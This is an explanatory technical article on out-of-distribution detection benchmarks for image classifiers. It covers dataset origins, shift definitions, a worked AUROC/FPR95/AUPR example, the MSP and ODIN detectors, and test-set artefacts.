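# Testing image classifiers on unseen classes: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet against SVHN and Places365

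## Classifiers shown images of classes they never learned

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a list fixed before training. Researchers usually build one by training a neural network on labelled pictures, adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels. CIFAR-10, a small collection of pictures used for this since 2009, has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has no output for anything else, so it assigns a photograph of a house number to one of these ten classes, perhaps "ship" or "frog".

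Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to identify images of classes a classifier never learned. Images from the same source and classes as the training data are in-distribution (ID). In the usual image benchmarks, OOD images come from a different source and show none of the classes the classifier learned. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a food classifier that should reject users' selfies instead of labeling them as a dish. A more serious example in the survey is a driving system that should hand control back to a human when an unfamiliar object appears on the road.

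Researchers train a classifier on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or the much larger ImageNet. They then show it held-out images from that dataset together with images from a different one, often SVHN (house numbers) or Places365 (scenes), and check whether a number computed from the network can be used to separate the two sets.

### From an image to a score

A classifying network does its work in two stages. A long stack of layers turns the pixels into a vector of numbers, the features. The final layer then computes one number per class from these features, multiplying each feature by a learned weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. The results are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities: with logits z₁ to z₁₀, class 1 receives

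exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀)),

and likewise for the others, so that the ten probabilities sum to one. Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, the technical report that introduced the CIFAR datasets, took the most probable class as the prediction, which is still the ordinary rule.

Suppose the logit for "ship" is 5 and the other nine are 0. Since exp(5) is about 148 and exp(0) is 1, softmax gives "ship" a probability of 148/157, or 94%. Subtracting 8 from every logit, so that "ship" has −3 and the rest −8, leaves this probability unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The 94% therefore measures only how strongly the network favors "ship" over the other nine classes. No probability is reserved for "none of these", and the network had no chance to learn that answer because every training image belonged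 to one of the ten classes. An experiment is needed to find out whether an image of a house number produces ten nearly equal probabilities or a confident "ship".

A detector adds a second decision to the classifier's choice of label. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a shared platform for testing detectors, describes this decision as a score plus a threshold: compute a number S(x) for the image x, and declare the image OOD if S(x) reaches a threshold λ, which varies by case. The simplest score is based on the largest softmax probability, with the direction reversed because a low probability is meant to signal an unfamiliar image. With a probability cut-off of 70%, the image that received 94% would pass as ID, and the classifier's label would stand.

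Other scores use the largest logit, or otherwise depend on the length of the feature vector, so they retain the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. This level may be useful, because *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) found that a network trained on CIFAR-10 produced longer feature vectors for CIFAR-10 images than for unfamiliar ones. All of these scores can be added to a trained classifier without retraining it. Researchers use measures such as AUROC and FPR95 to evaluate how well the scores separate ID from OOD images. A good detector must also preserve the classifier's accuracy on its original classes.

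### Where the images come from

Both CIFAR datasets are subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, which groups at MIT and New York University published in 2008. Those groups had searched the web for every non-abstract English noun in WordNet, a lexical database, and shrunk the results to 32×32 pixels. Each image's only label was its search term, which was often wrong. Krizhevsky was studying whether features learned from unlabelled images help a program recognise objects. He needed reliable labels to measure this, so he paid students to remove mislabelled images. The students were told to keep an image only if it was photo-realistic, showed a single prominent instance of the object, and had a class name that was a likely answer to the question "What is in this picture?" The datasets are named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funded the project.

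CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 6,000 images each, and CIFAR-100, which Krizhevsky collected by the same method, has a hundred classes with 600 each. Each dataset is split into 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Both were drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew in 2020 after other researchers found racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels, but the CIFAR datasets remained in use. The two datasets share no classes. CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks, for example, and CIFAR-10 excludes pickup trucks from both "automobile" and "truck". Of all the datasets in these tests, CIFAR-100 comes closest to having been designed for testing classifiers on unseen classes, since Krizhevsky remarked in 2009 that its classes could serve as negative examples for CIFAR-10.

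SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains more than 600,000 digits from house numbers in Google's street-level photographs. Netzer, Wang and colleagues at Google and Stanford introduced it in 2011 in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*. They wanted to read house numbers because a number with a known position makes a map's addresses more accurate. They ran an automatic detector over the photographs to find candidate patches, then paid online workers to screen and transcribe them. The main training set has 73,257 digits and the test set has 26,032. The team also offered SVHN as a harder successor to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that programs could already read almost perfectly. Their best program read 90.6% of the SVHN test digits correctly, against an estimated 98% for people. In one version of the dataset, every digit is cropped and resized to 32×32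 pixels, the size of a CIFAR image, so the digits fit a CIFAR network without further preparation.

ImageNet, which Jia Deng and colleagues introduced in 2009, is a much larger collection of labelled photographs. Like Tiny Images, it was built from searches for WordNet terms, but people checked the results. Most tests use ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Most of ImageNet's classes are kinds of object, so Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2018) built *Places*, a collection of similar scale for recognising scenes such as bedrooms, canyons and train station platforms. They started from a list of words that can complete the phrase "I am in a place", combined each with adjectives such as "messy" or "sunny" to vary the search results, and had online workers check the photographs. Places365, the subset that covers 365 categories, has 1,803,460 training images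 in its standard version.

The original photographs in Places are at least 200×200 pixels. Researchers shrink them to 32×32 for CIFAR classifiers, which leaves even the smallest with fewer than 3% of its pixels. A CIFAR label names the one prominent object in an image, while a Places label names the whole scene, which can include a car or a dog. Zhang and colleagues leave 1,305 Places365 images out of their CIFAR tests because their content overlaps with CIFAR's.

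### Semantic shift and covariate shift

Let X be an image and Y its label, with P the distribution of the training data and P′ that of the test data. In covariate shift, P′(X) differs from P(X), but the classes and the way labels depend on images, P(Y|X), stay the same. For example, a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. In semantic shift, as Yang and colleagues define it, P′(Y) differs from P(Y). Taken literally, this definition includes a test set with the same ten classes in different proportions, such as twice as many dogs as cats. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls such changes label shift and reserves semantic shift for the appearance of new classes. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) keeps the formula with P(Y) but also ties it to unseen classes. The narrower sense, in which the true label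 of the test image is outside the set of training labels, is the one that matters for the benchmarks.

Usage is less settled than the formulas suggest. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), another survey, defines semantic shift through the relationship between input and label. In their formal set-up, Wang and colleagues let P(Y|X) change and hold P(X) fixed. This fits the benchmarks badly because house numbers hardly ever occur among CIFAR-10's images, so P(X) has plainly changed too. Later the paper gives a better account, in which an image's semantic attributes determine its category and its covariate attributes can vary without changing it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) draws the same distinction, but notes that what counts as semantic depends on the labels chosen for a dataset. "Beach" and "snow" are labels in ImageNet-21K, the larger parent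 of ImageNet-1K, but would be background in another dataset.

What counts as "semantic" in these benchmarks depends only on the labels, as the definition in *OpenOOD v1.5* shows. Zhang and colleagues call a distribution OOD if almost all of its probability can be enclosed in a region where the training distribution has practically none. The region is a set of image-label pairs. If the two datasets share no classes, the set of all pairs whose label is missing from the training list contains all of the test distribution and none of the training distribution, whatever the images look like. By that definition, a pickup truck is as fully OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier as a house number is, although most people would accept "truck" as an answer.

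Four images, all shown to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, illustrate how the two kinds of shift combine.

| Image | Among the ten classes? | Low-level appearance | Shift | Desired result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog from the CIFAR-10 test set | Yes | As in training | None | "Dog" |
| The same dog, blurred | Yes | Changed | Covariate | "Dog" |
| Apple from CIFAR-100 | No | Much as in training | Semantic | Flag as OOD |
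| Digit from SVHN | No | Changed | Semantic and covariate | Flag as OOD |

A detector that reacts only to low-level appearance, such as texture and sharpness, would flag the digit, miss the apple and wrongly flag the blurred dog. A detector that reacts only to whether the class is known would get all four right. If the test consists only of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and SVHN digits, both detectors would get a perfect score, so the test can't distinguish them.

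SVHN digits differ from CIFAR images in ways that have little to do with being digits. A CIFAR image is a whole web photograph shrunk to 32×32 pixels. An SVHN image is a small patch cut from a much larger photograph, in which the median character was only 28 pixels high and the smallest, at 9 pixels, had to be enlarged several times to fill the frame. Wang and colleagues found traces of such differences inside a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. They trained it on four of the CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the largest activation at four successive depths. Images from the six withheld classes produced much the same early activations as images from the known classes, and differed only in later layers. SVHN digits produced markedly different activations from the start, which they attributed to image statistics and low-level features unlike those of CIFAR-10. Surprisingly, the digits'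 activations became closer to those of the known classes in the later layers, nearest to the logits.

The apple is not a perfectly clean example either. Yang and colleagues point out that a shift in P(Y) also shifts P(X), since apples do not look like dogs. CIFAR-100 does share CIFAR-10's image source, image size and selection rules, but its classes are loosely defined. Krizhevsky admits on the datasets' web page that mushrooms, which CIFAR-100 groups with apples under "fruit and vegetables", are neither fruit nor vegetables. Wang and colleagues consider small datasets without an explicit taxonomy poorly suited to defining semantic shift.

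The table's result for the blurred dog reflects a sensible convention. Zhang and colleagues count such images as in-distribution because a classifier should cope with blur. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a user may prefer that the system reject any image unlike its training data, even if it shows a familiar class. In Wang and colleagues' example of a car's vision system trained only on daytime images, warnings would be useful both for nightfall and for objects the system never learned, such as bicycles.

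One way to keep appearance steady is to take the known and unknown classes from a single dataset. Open-set recognition, a closely related field with the same aim, usually does this, for instance by training on six classes of MNIST and treating the other four as unknown. OOD detection normally trains on all the classes of one dataset and takes the unknown classes from other datasets. A single trained classifier can then be tested on many datasets, but the images differ in much more than their class.

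### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Researchers sort the outside datasets by how much they resemble the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues class CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as near-OOD because their images also show specific objects. They class SVHN, Places365, MNIST and a set of textures as far-OOD because these images "deviate much from ID images in both semantic meaning and low-level statistics", and they expect this group to be easier to detect. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 in the near-OOD group, and the far-OOD group stays the same.

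Outside datasets are hard to sort by semantic closeness to ImageNet because its 1,000 training classes are so varied. Zhang and colleagues instead looked at how well existing detectors performed on each outside dataset, then labelled the difficult datasets near-OOD and the easy ones far-OOD. For ImageNet, the finding that detectors do better on far-OOD images therefore follows from how the groups were made, and is not evidence that semantic distance makes an unseen class easy to detect.

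## How detection is scored, with a worked example

A classifier's accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly. A CIFAR-10 classifier always scores zero on SVHN digits, because none of its ten labels is correct for a house number. Its accuracy is the same whether it labels a digit a ship with 94% probability or spreads its probability evenly over all ten classes, even though the even spread could serve as a warning. Researchers therefore ignore the label on unknown images and score only the detector's decision between ID and OOD, which has a right answer for every test image.

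Accuracy is a poor measure of that decision too, because it misleads when one group is far larger than the other. If 100 of 10,000 images are unknown, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warned of this problem in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, where they proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a detection score. They used AUROC and AUPR, two measures that don't require choosing a threshold. Most later papers add a measure at one fixed threshold, usually FPR95.

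### Ranking forty images

These measures come from two-way classification, where researchers label one group "positive" and the other "negative". If OOD images are the positives, the true-positive rate is the share of OOD images that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of ID images that it flags by mistake.

Take twenty CIFAR-10 test images and twenty SVHN digits, with these invented values for the classifier's confidence (MSP):

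| Confidence | CIFAR-10 images | SVHN digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0 |

A detector flags every image whose confidence is below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off catches more digits but also flags more CIFAR-10 images. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every cut-off. The area under this curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID image, here from CIFAR-10, has higher confidence than a randomly chosen OOD image. Random scores give an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

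This makes AUROC easy to compute by hand. Pairing every CIFAR-10 image with every digit gives 400 pairs. The fourteen images at 0.99 rank above all twenty digits, which makes 280 correct pairs. The four at 0.90 rank above 19 digits each, which adds 76. The image at 0.60 ranks above ten digits, and the one at 0.40 ranks above none. The total is 366 correct pairs out of 400, so the AUROC is 91.5%. There are no ties between the two groups here, but when ties occur, the formula in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey of the same problem for data structured as networks, gives each tied pair half credit.

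Treating the CIFAR-10 images as positive instead would leave the AUROC at 91.5%. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the score leaves the same pairs in the right order.

### Two meanings of FPR95

FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate reaches 95%, or nineteen out of twenty in the example. Unlike AUROC, it depends on which group is treated as positive.

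The same classifier, images and scores give different FPR95 values depending on which images count as positives. If ID images are positives, the detector must accept nineteen of the twenty CIFAR-10 images, so it has to accept everything with a confidence of 0.60 or more. Ten of the twenty digits also pass, so FPR95 is 50%. If OOD images are positives, the detector must flag nineteen of the twenty digits, so it has to flag everything with a confidence of 0.85 or below. That includes two of the twenty CIFAR-10 images, so FPR95 is 10%.

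Both conventions have been in use for years. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, treats ID images as positives. Its FPR95 is the share of unknown images accepted as known when 95% of known images are accepted. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which proposed training classifiers to make low-confidence predictions on an auxiliary set of images, treats OOD images as positives. Its FPR95 is the share of known images wrongly flagged as unknown when the detector catches 95% of the unknown ones. The FPR95 figures in the two papers therefore measure different quantities.

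For the OpenOOD benchmark, Zhang and colleagues state that OOD samples are positive and ID samples negative. They cite Hendrycks and Gimpel as a precedent, but the precedent is ambiguous because Hendrycks and Gimpel described the known test images as the positives in their image experiments, then reported AUPR both ways. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) extended OpenOOD to medical images and also declared OOD samples positive, but they defined FPR95 as the false-positive rate when the classifier handles 95% of the ID data correctly. If "correctly" refers to the detector's decision, the two statements conflict, because accepting 95% of the negatives fixes the false-positive rate at 5% for every detector.

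Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, noticed the mismatch across the literature and found that some papers never state which group is positive. Two papers from May 2026 still differ. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* takes ID samples as positives, while *What Information Matters?*, a paper on graph data, counts the ID samples that a detector wrongly flags as OOD. Software libraries also differ. The detectors library labels ID samples as positive, whereas pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* computes the rate with OOD samples as positive. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) uses a clearer notation, FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95, to show which group each rate is measured on (S-OOD stands for samples with a semantic shift).

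The choice also affects how an engineer would set the threshold in practice. With ID images as positives, the threshold depends only on known images, so the engineer could set it before seeing any unknown ones. It would stay at 0.60 if apples from CIFAR-100 replaced the digits. With OOD images as positives, the threshold depends on the unknown images and can change from one test set to the next. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to this because a deployed system needs a single threshold for whatever images it receives. They recommend setting the threshold on ID data, or on separate OOD images not used in the final test, and then keeping it for every OOD dataset.

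Detection error, a less common measure, has a similar ambiguity. Liang and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of known images pass, then averaged the two error rates, which assumes equal numbers of known and unknown images. In the example, this gives (5% + 50%)/2 = 27.5%. The May 2026 paper that takes ID samples as positives uses the smallest error over all thresholds, which is 7.5% in the example.

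### Base rates and false alarms

The true-positive rate and the false-positive rate each describe a single group, so neither they nor the AUROC calculated from them changes if the test contains more images from one group. However, a user who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right, which depends on the base rate of unknown images, meaning how common they are.

A detector that accepts everything at 0.60 or above flags half of the digits and 5% of the CIFAR-10 images. If it processes 10,000 images, of which 100 are unknown, and the confidences are distributed as in the example, it flags 50 unknown images and 495 of the 9,900 known ones. Only 50 of the 545 alarms are right, about 9%. The stricter setting, which flags everything at 0.85 or below, catches 95 unknown images but also flags 990 known ones, so again about 9% of the alarms are right.

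Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Recall, another name for the true-positive rate, is the share of unknown images caught. AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. One way to compute it is to lower the alarm threshold step by step, multiply each gain in recall by the precision at that point, and add up the products. A random detector's AUPR is roughly the fraction of test images that are positives, while its AUROC is about 50% whatever that fraction is.

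Changing only the mix of images in the example gives the following results. The last column uses the threshold at which 95% of known images pass.

| Unknown images | AUROC | AUPR, OOD positive | AUPR, ID positive | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91.5% | 89.8% | 94.7% | 90.9% |
| 1 in 6 | 91.5% | 64.3% | 98.5% | 66.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 91.5% | 8.5% | 99.9% | 9.2% |

The middle row has the mix that Hendrycks and colleagues used in 2018, one OOD image for every five ID images. They reported a similar gap between the measures for a CIFAR-10 classifier scored by MSP, with an average AUROC of 89.3% but an AUPR of only 59.2%. Two years earlier, Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported an AUROC of 95% and an AUPR of 97% for a CIFAR-10 classifier shown scenes from a dataset called SUN, also with OOD images as positives. The two AUPR figures, nearly 40 points apart, are not comparable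 because the tests had different proportions of OOD images. Two-thirds of the images in the SUN test were OOD, so random scores would have given an AUPR of 67%, against about 17% in the later tests. Hendrycks and Gimpel printed the chance level beside each AUPR so that readers can see such differences.

Dataset sizes can set the base rate by accident. If a test used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and all 26,032 SVHN test digits, with digits as positives, a random detector would get an AUPR of about 72%. The graph survey reports AUPR separately for each share of OOD samples, so its results don't rely on one arbitrary mix.

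### Reading a high AUROC

Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale on which an AUROC of 90% or more is "excellent", though they called the scale debatable and imprecise. The detector in the example meets that threshold, but at a base rate of 1%, roughly ten out of eleven of its alarms would be false.

Such a detector could still help someone clean a photo collection, because the 545 flagged images include 50 unknown ones, while 545 images picked at random would contain about five. But a car that braked at every alarm would be unusable. For at least half of the alarms to be right while the detector catches 95 of the 100 unknown images, it could flag at most 95 of the 9,900 known ones, a false-positive rate just under 1%. AUROC covers the whole range of false-positive rates, most of which would be irrelevant to that car. *What Information Matters?* also warns that AUROC can look too optimistic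 when OOD cases are rare, and recommends AUPR for such tests.

An AUROC of 91.5% therefore means only that the score usually ranks a known image above an unknown one from this particular dataset. Comparing two detectors' AUROCs on the same images is reasonable, and results are easier to read across datasets because chance is always 50%. Predicting how a detector would behave in use also requires a threshold chosen in advance, both error rates at that threshold, and an estimate of how often unknown images will appear.

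### Attempts at better measures

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also criticised AUROC for ignoring the distance between scores. A detector that gives known images 0.49 and unknown ones 0.51 has an AUROC of 100%, the same as one that gives them 0 and 1, although a slight change could make the first detector's scores overlap. They proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), for OOD scores between 0 and 1. To calculate it, they plot the false-positive and false-negative rates against the threshold and average the areas under the two curves, so lower values are better. Three simulated detectors with a perfect AUROC had AUTCs from 5.2% to 42.7%.

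The two areas reduce to averages. The area under the false-positive curve is the mean OOD score of the known images, and the area under the false-negative curve is one minus the mean score of the unknown images. AUTC is therefore

½ × (1 + mean score of known images − mean score of unknown images).

In the example, with one minus the confidence as the OOD score, the mean score is 0.077 for in-distribution images and 0.34 for OOD images, and AUTC is 36.9%. Stretching the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 reduces AUTC to 27.7% without changing their ranking. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to scale. It matters for scores based on logits, which have no natural range from 0 to 1. They also concede that pushing scores towards 0 and 1 may conflict with calibration, where a score should match the probability that an image is OOD.

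More recent work mostly adds to the standard measures. In their medical benchmark, Gutbrod and colleagues combine the two versions of AUPR, one with ID samples as positives and one with OOD samples as positives, in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller value. For the one-in-a-hundred row above, the harmonic mean would be about 16%, while the ordinary average would be 54%. A near-perfect result on the common group therefore can't make up for a poor one on the rare group, although the combined figure still depends on the mix of images.

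*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) examines whether AUROC and FPR95 are enough for safety-critical object detection, where a program must locate and name the objects in a picture. The program can miss an unfamiliar object, and neither measure counts these misses. The paper adds measures from open-set object detection, including precision on unknown objects. In the CIFAR and ImageNet tests, every image receives a score, so an unknown image is counted even when the detector misjudges it.

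## The first detectors and test sets, 2016 to 2018

Most later work on these benchmarks compares its results with three early detectors: maximum softmax probability (MSP), ODIN and Outlier Exposure. The papers that introduced them also took datasets built for other purposes and used their images as the unknown inputs. Some of those images were easy to detect for reasons unrelated to their classes.

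### Confidence as a detection score

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed maximum softmax probability (MSP) in 2016 to test whether an ordinary classifier provides enough information to flag its own mistakes and images of unknown classes. MSP needs almost no extra computation because the classifier already calculates the softmax probabilities.

The test required images with no correct label, so they reused datasets that other groups had collected. A network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits received handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, letters in printed typefaces, and black-and-white CIFAR-10 images. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 received photographs from SUN, which covers 397 kinds of scene, and random noise.

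On SUN scenes, the CIFAR-10 network's maximum softmax probability (MSP) averaged 72%. None of its ten labels was correct, so 72% was far too high as an estimate of the chance of being right. MSP still separated the scenes from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 95%. For the CIFAR-100 network, the average was 56% and the AUROC was 91%. If the probability had been spread evenly across the classes, each would have received 10% from the CIFAR-10 network and 1% from the CIFAR-100 network.

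The high probabilities come from the exponential function in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large ratios. If nine logits are equal and the tenth is 3.14 higher, the tenth class gets a probability of 72%. If it is 6.8 higher, the probability is 99%. Ten logits would be equal only by coincidence, so almost any image gives one class a higher logit than the others, and even a modest difference can produce a high probability.

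A confidence score can rank familiar images above unknown ones without being a correct probability. During training, the network's loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, so familiar images tend to end up with very large leads, while unknown images usually get smaller ones. If most CIFAR-10 images score above 99% and most scenes score around 72%, a cut-off between the two values works well, even though neither number is a useful estimate of how often the label is right for a scene. On MNIST, the network's average confidence on random noise was 91%, but the AUROC was still 90%.

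These AUROCs may be slightly inflated. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the known group in one place as all test images and in another as only the correctly classified ones. Their reported chance levels fit the second description better, because they differ between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 although both datasets have 10,000 test images. Excluding misclassified images would raise the AUROC by removing many of the known images with low confidence. The CIFAR-100 network misclassified about a fifth of its test images, and its average confidence on those was 66%, not far above the 56% it gave to scenes.

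All of these image tests took their unknowns from another dataset or from noise. For text, Hendrycks and Gimpel also withheld classes from a single dataset. When they trained a classifier on messages from fifteen internet newsgroups and tested it on messages from five others, the AUROC was only 75%. It was 94% or 95% when they tested a film review classifier on texts from other review collections. The newsgroup result was an early sign that unknown classes from the same source can be harder to detect, but they were not always harder, since two tests that withheld classes of news stories gave 92% and 95%.

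### How ODIN changes the score

A year later, Liang and colleagues introduced ODIN, which kept the trained classifier and still used its top probability, but added two steps to make the scores of known and unknown images differ more.

The first step divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. If f₁(x) to f_N(x) are the logits for image x, class i receives

S_i(x; T) = exp(f_i(x)/T) / (exp(f₁(x)/T) + … + exp(f_N(x)/T)).

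Setting T to 1 gives the ordinary softmax. A large T pushes all the probabilities towards 1/N but leaves the predicted class unchanged.

The next step alters the image slightly. ODIN computes the gradient of the logarithm of the top probability with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower that probability. It then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises it:

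x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log S_ŷ(x; T)),

where ŷ is the predicted class and "sign" keeps only the direction of each change. The altered image x̃ goes through the network again, and its top probability at temperature T is the detection score. For the label itself, Liang and colleagues use the original image, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

A temperature can help because it can change the order of two images, even though it flattens the probabilities of both. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog logits of 10 for "dog", 8 for "cat" and 0 for the other eight classes, and gives a house number 5 for "ship" and 0 for the other nine. At T = 1, the dog's top probability is 88% and the house number's is 94%, so MSP ranks them in the wrong order. At T = 1000, the values are 10.08% and 10.05%. The order is now right, and the small gap is enough because a detector needs only the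 right order and a suitable threshold.

At T = 1, the top probability depends mostly on the top class's lead over the second-highest class. At a high temperature it depends almost entirely on the average lead over all the other classes, which is 9.1 for the dog and 5 for the house number. Liang and colleagues showed this by approximating the softmax for large T. They argued that the pattern is typical because a dog looks like a cat but very unlike a truck, so one class has a logit close to the top one and the others are much lower. In their unknown images, the classes below the top one tended to have similar logits. They also proved that, without the pixel change, the detection error approaches a fixed value as T grows, and they saw little further gain above T = 100.

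The pixel change works if known images respond to it more strongly. For small ε,

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε × (the sum of the absolute values of the gradient),

and Liang and colleagues found that this sum tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for unknown images with the same score. The same small push therefore raises the known image further. The technique reverses a well-known way of fooling classifiers, in which an attacker shifts the pixels to lower the probability of the correct class. If ε is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

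### Large gains on some test sets

Liang and colleagues used images from Tiny ImageNet, LSUN (another scene collection) and part of SUN as unknowns, along with two kinds of random noise. They made two versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, one by cropping a random 32×32 patch from each picture and one by shrinking the whole picture to that size. Their best-known result used the Tiny ImageNet patches and a DenseNet, a 100-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN reduced FPR95, here the share of unknown images accepted as known, from 34.7% to 4.3%.

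The gain varied greatly with the network and the unknown images, as these FPR95 values show.

| Classifier | Unknown images | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet patches | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet patches | 38.9% | 23.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet patches | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
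| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |

A Wide ResNet, which has a different design and was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10, gained much less from ODIN on the same patches. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, ODIN raised the AUROC only from 76.1% to 76.7%.

Tiny ImageNet pictures are 64×64 pixels, so each patch covers a quarter of a picture and may show only fur or sky, while a CIFAR image shows a whole object. Liang and colleagues measured the distance between datasets from their raw images and found that the patches were about four times as far from CIFAR-100 as the shrunken pictures. They attributed this to the patches containing only local detail.

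They also split CIFAR-100 into 80 classes for training and 20 for testing, so that all the images came from the same source. The DenseNet's FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%. In one example, the network's outputs for a red pepper, an unknown class, closely resembled its outputs for an apple, a class it had learned. Temperature scaling and small changes to the pixels can do little to separate two images that produce nearly the same logits.

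### Tuning on the test data

ODIN has two settings, the temperature T and ε, and Liang and colleagues chose them separately for each unknown dataset. They held out 1,000 of its images, tried ten values of T and 21 of ε, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. They then reported the result on the remaining images. The tuning and test images didn't overlap, but the detector was still tuned to the kind of unknown image it was tested on. Someone who installs a detector in a car can't collect 1,000 examples of an unexpected input in advance. Zhang and colleagues list this kind of tuning among the practices that lead to overoptimistic results, and Hendrycks and colleagues declined to compare their figures directly with ODIN's because of it.

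Liang and colleagues had anticipated this objection and, in an appendix, tuned ODIN on one unknown dataset and tested it on the others. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, tuning on pure noise still gave an FPR95 of 4.3% on Tiny ImageNet patches, and the worst choice, LSUN patches, gave 6.6%. On shrunken Tiny ImageNet pictures, the worst choice raised the FPR95 from 7.5% to 14.9%, compared with about 41% for MSP. Tuning on the test data therefore can't explain most of ODIN's gain on these datasets.

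However, all the datasets in that check clearly differ from CIFAR. When Liang and colleagues tuned the DenseNet on the 20 withheld CIFAR-100 classes, the best settings were a temperature of 1 and an ε of 0.0002. For the photographs from other datasets, the same network worked best with a temperature of 1,000 and an ε at least ten times as large. With the settings for the withheld classes, ODIN is nearly the same as MSP. To choose the settings, a user would therefore have to know in advance whether to expect unknown classes that resemble the known ones.

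Other researchers adopted ODIN's test sets and its practice of tuning for each pair of datasets. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, used the test sets to evaluate a network with an extra output that estimates the network's confidence. They added a more realistic test, which pools all the real unknown images and requires a single threshold for them. Yu and Aizawa (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*, still held out 1,000 labelled images for each pair of datasets to tune their method.

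### Artefacts from resizing

In *CSI*, Tack and colleagues (2020) found that the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images from the ODIN paper contained artificial noise left by faulty image processing. They confirmed this with a score that measures only how smoothly pixel values change across an image, since noise makes neighbouring pixels differ more.

*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) identifies resizing, typically with nearest-neighbour interpolation, as a key source of such noise. This method copies a single pixel from the large image into each pixel of the small one. Shrinking a 256×256 picture to 32×32 this way discards 63 of every 64 pixels, which leaves jagged edges and speckles. Smoother methods average neighbouring pixels instead. A detector can exploit the difference without using what the picture shows.

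Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, showed that a detector can score well on resized LSUN without any information about shapes or objects. They fitted a mixture of three bell curves to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images, one colour channel at a time, and flagged images whose pixel values were unlikely under this model. This detector scored 99.77%. When they used it to find a class withheld from CIFAR-10, its average precision, a measure like AUPR, was 11.17%. Random scores would give about 10% if one image in ten belongs to the withheld class.

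The LSUN patches were harder for this pixel model, which scored 58.06% on them. But most showed a single colour or texture with little structure, so measuring the strength of the edges in each image was enough alone to give an average precision of about 87.5%. A high score on either version of LSUN is therefore weak evidence that a detector responds to unfamiliar classes.

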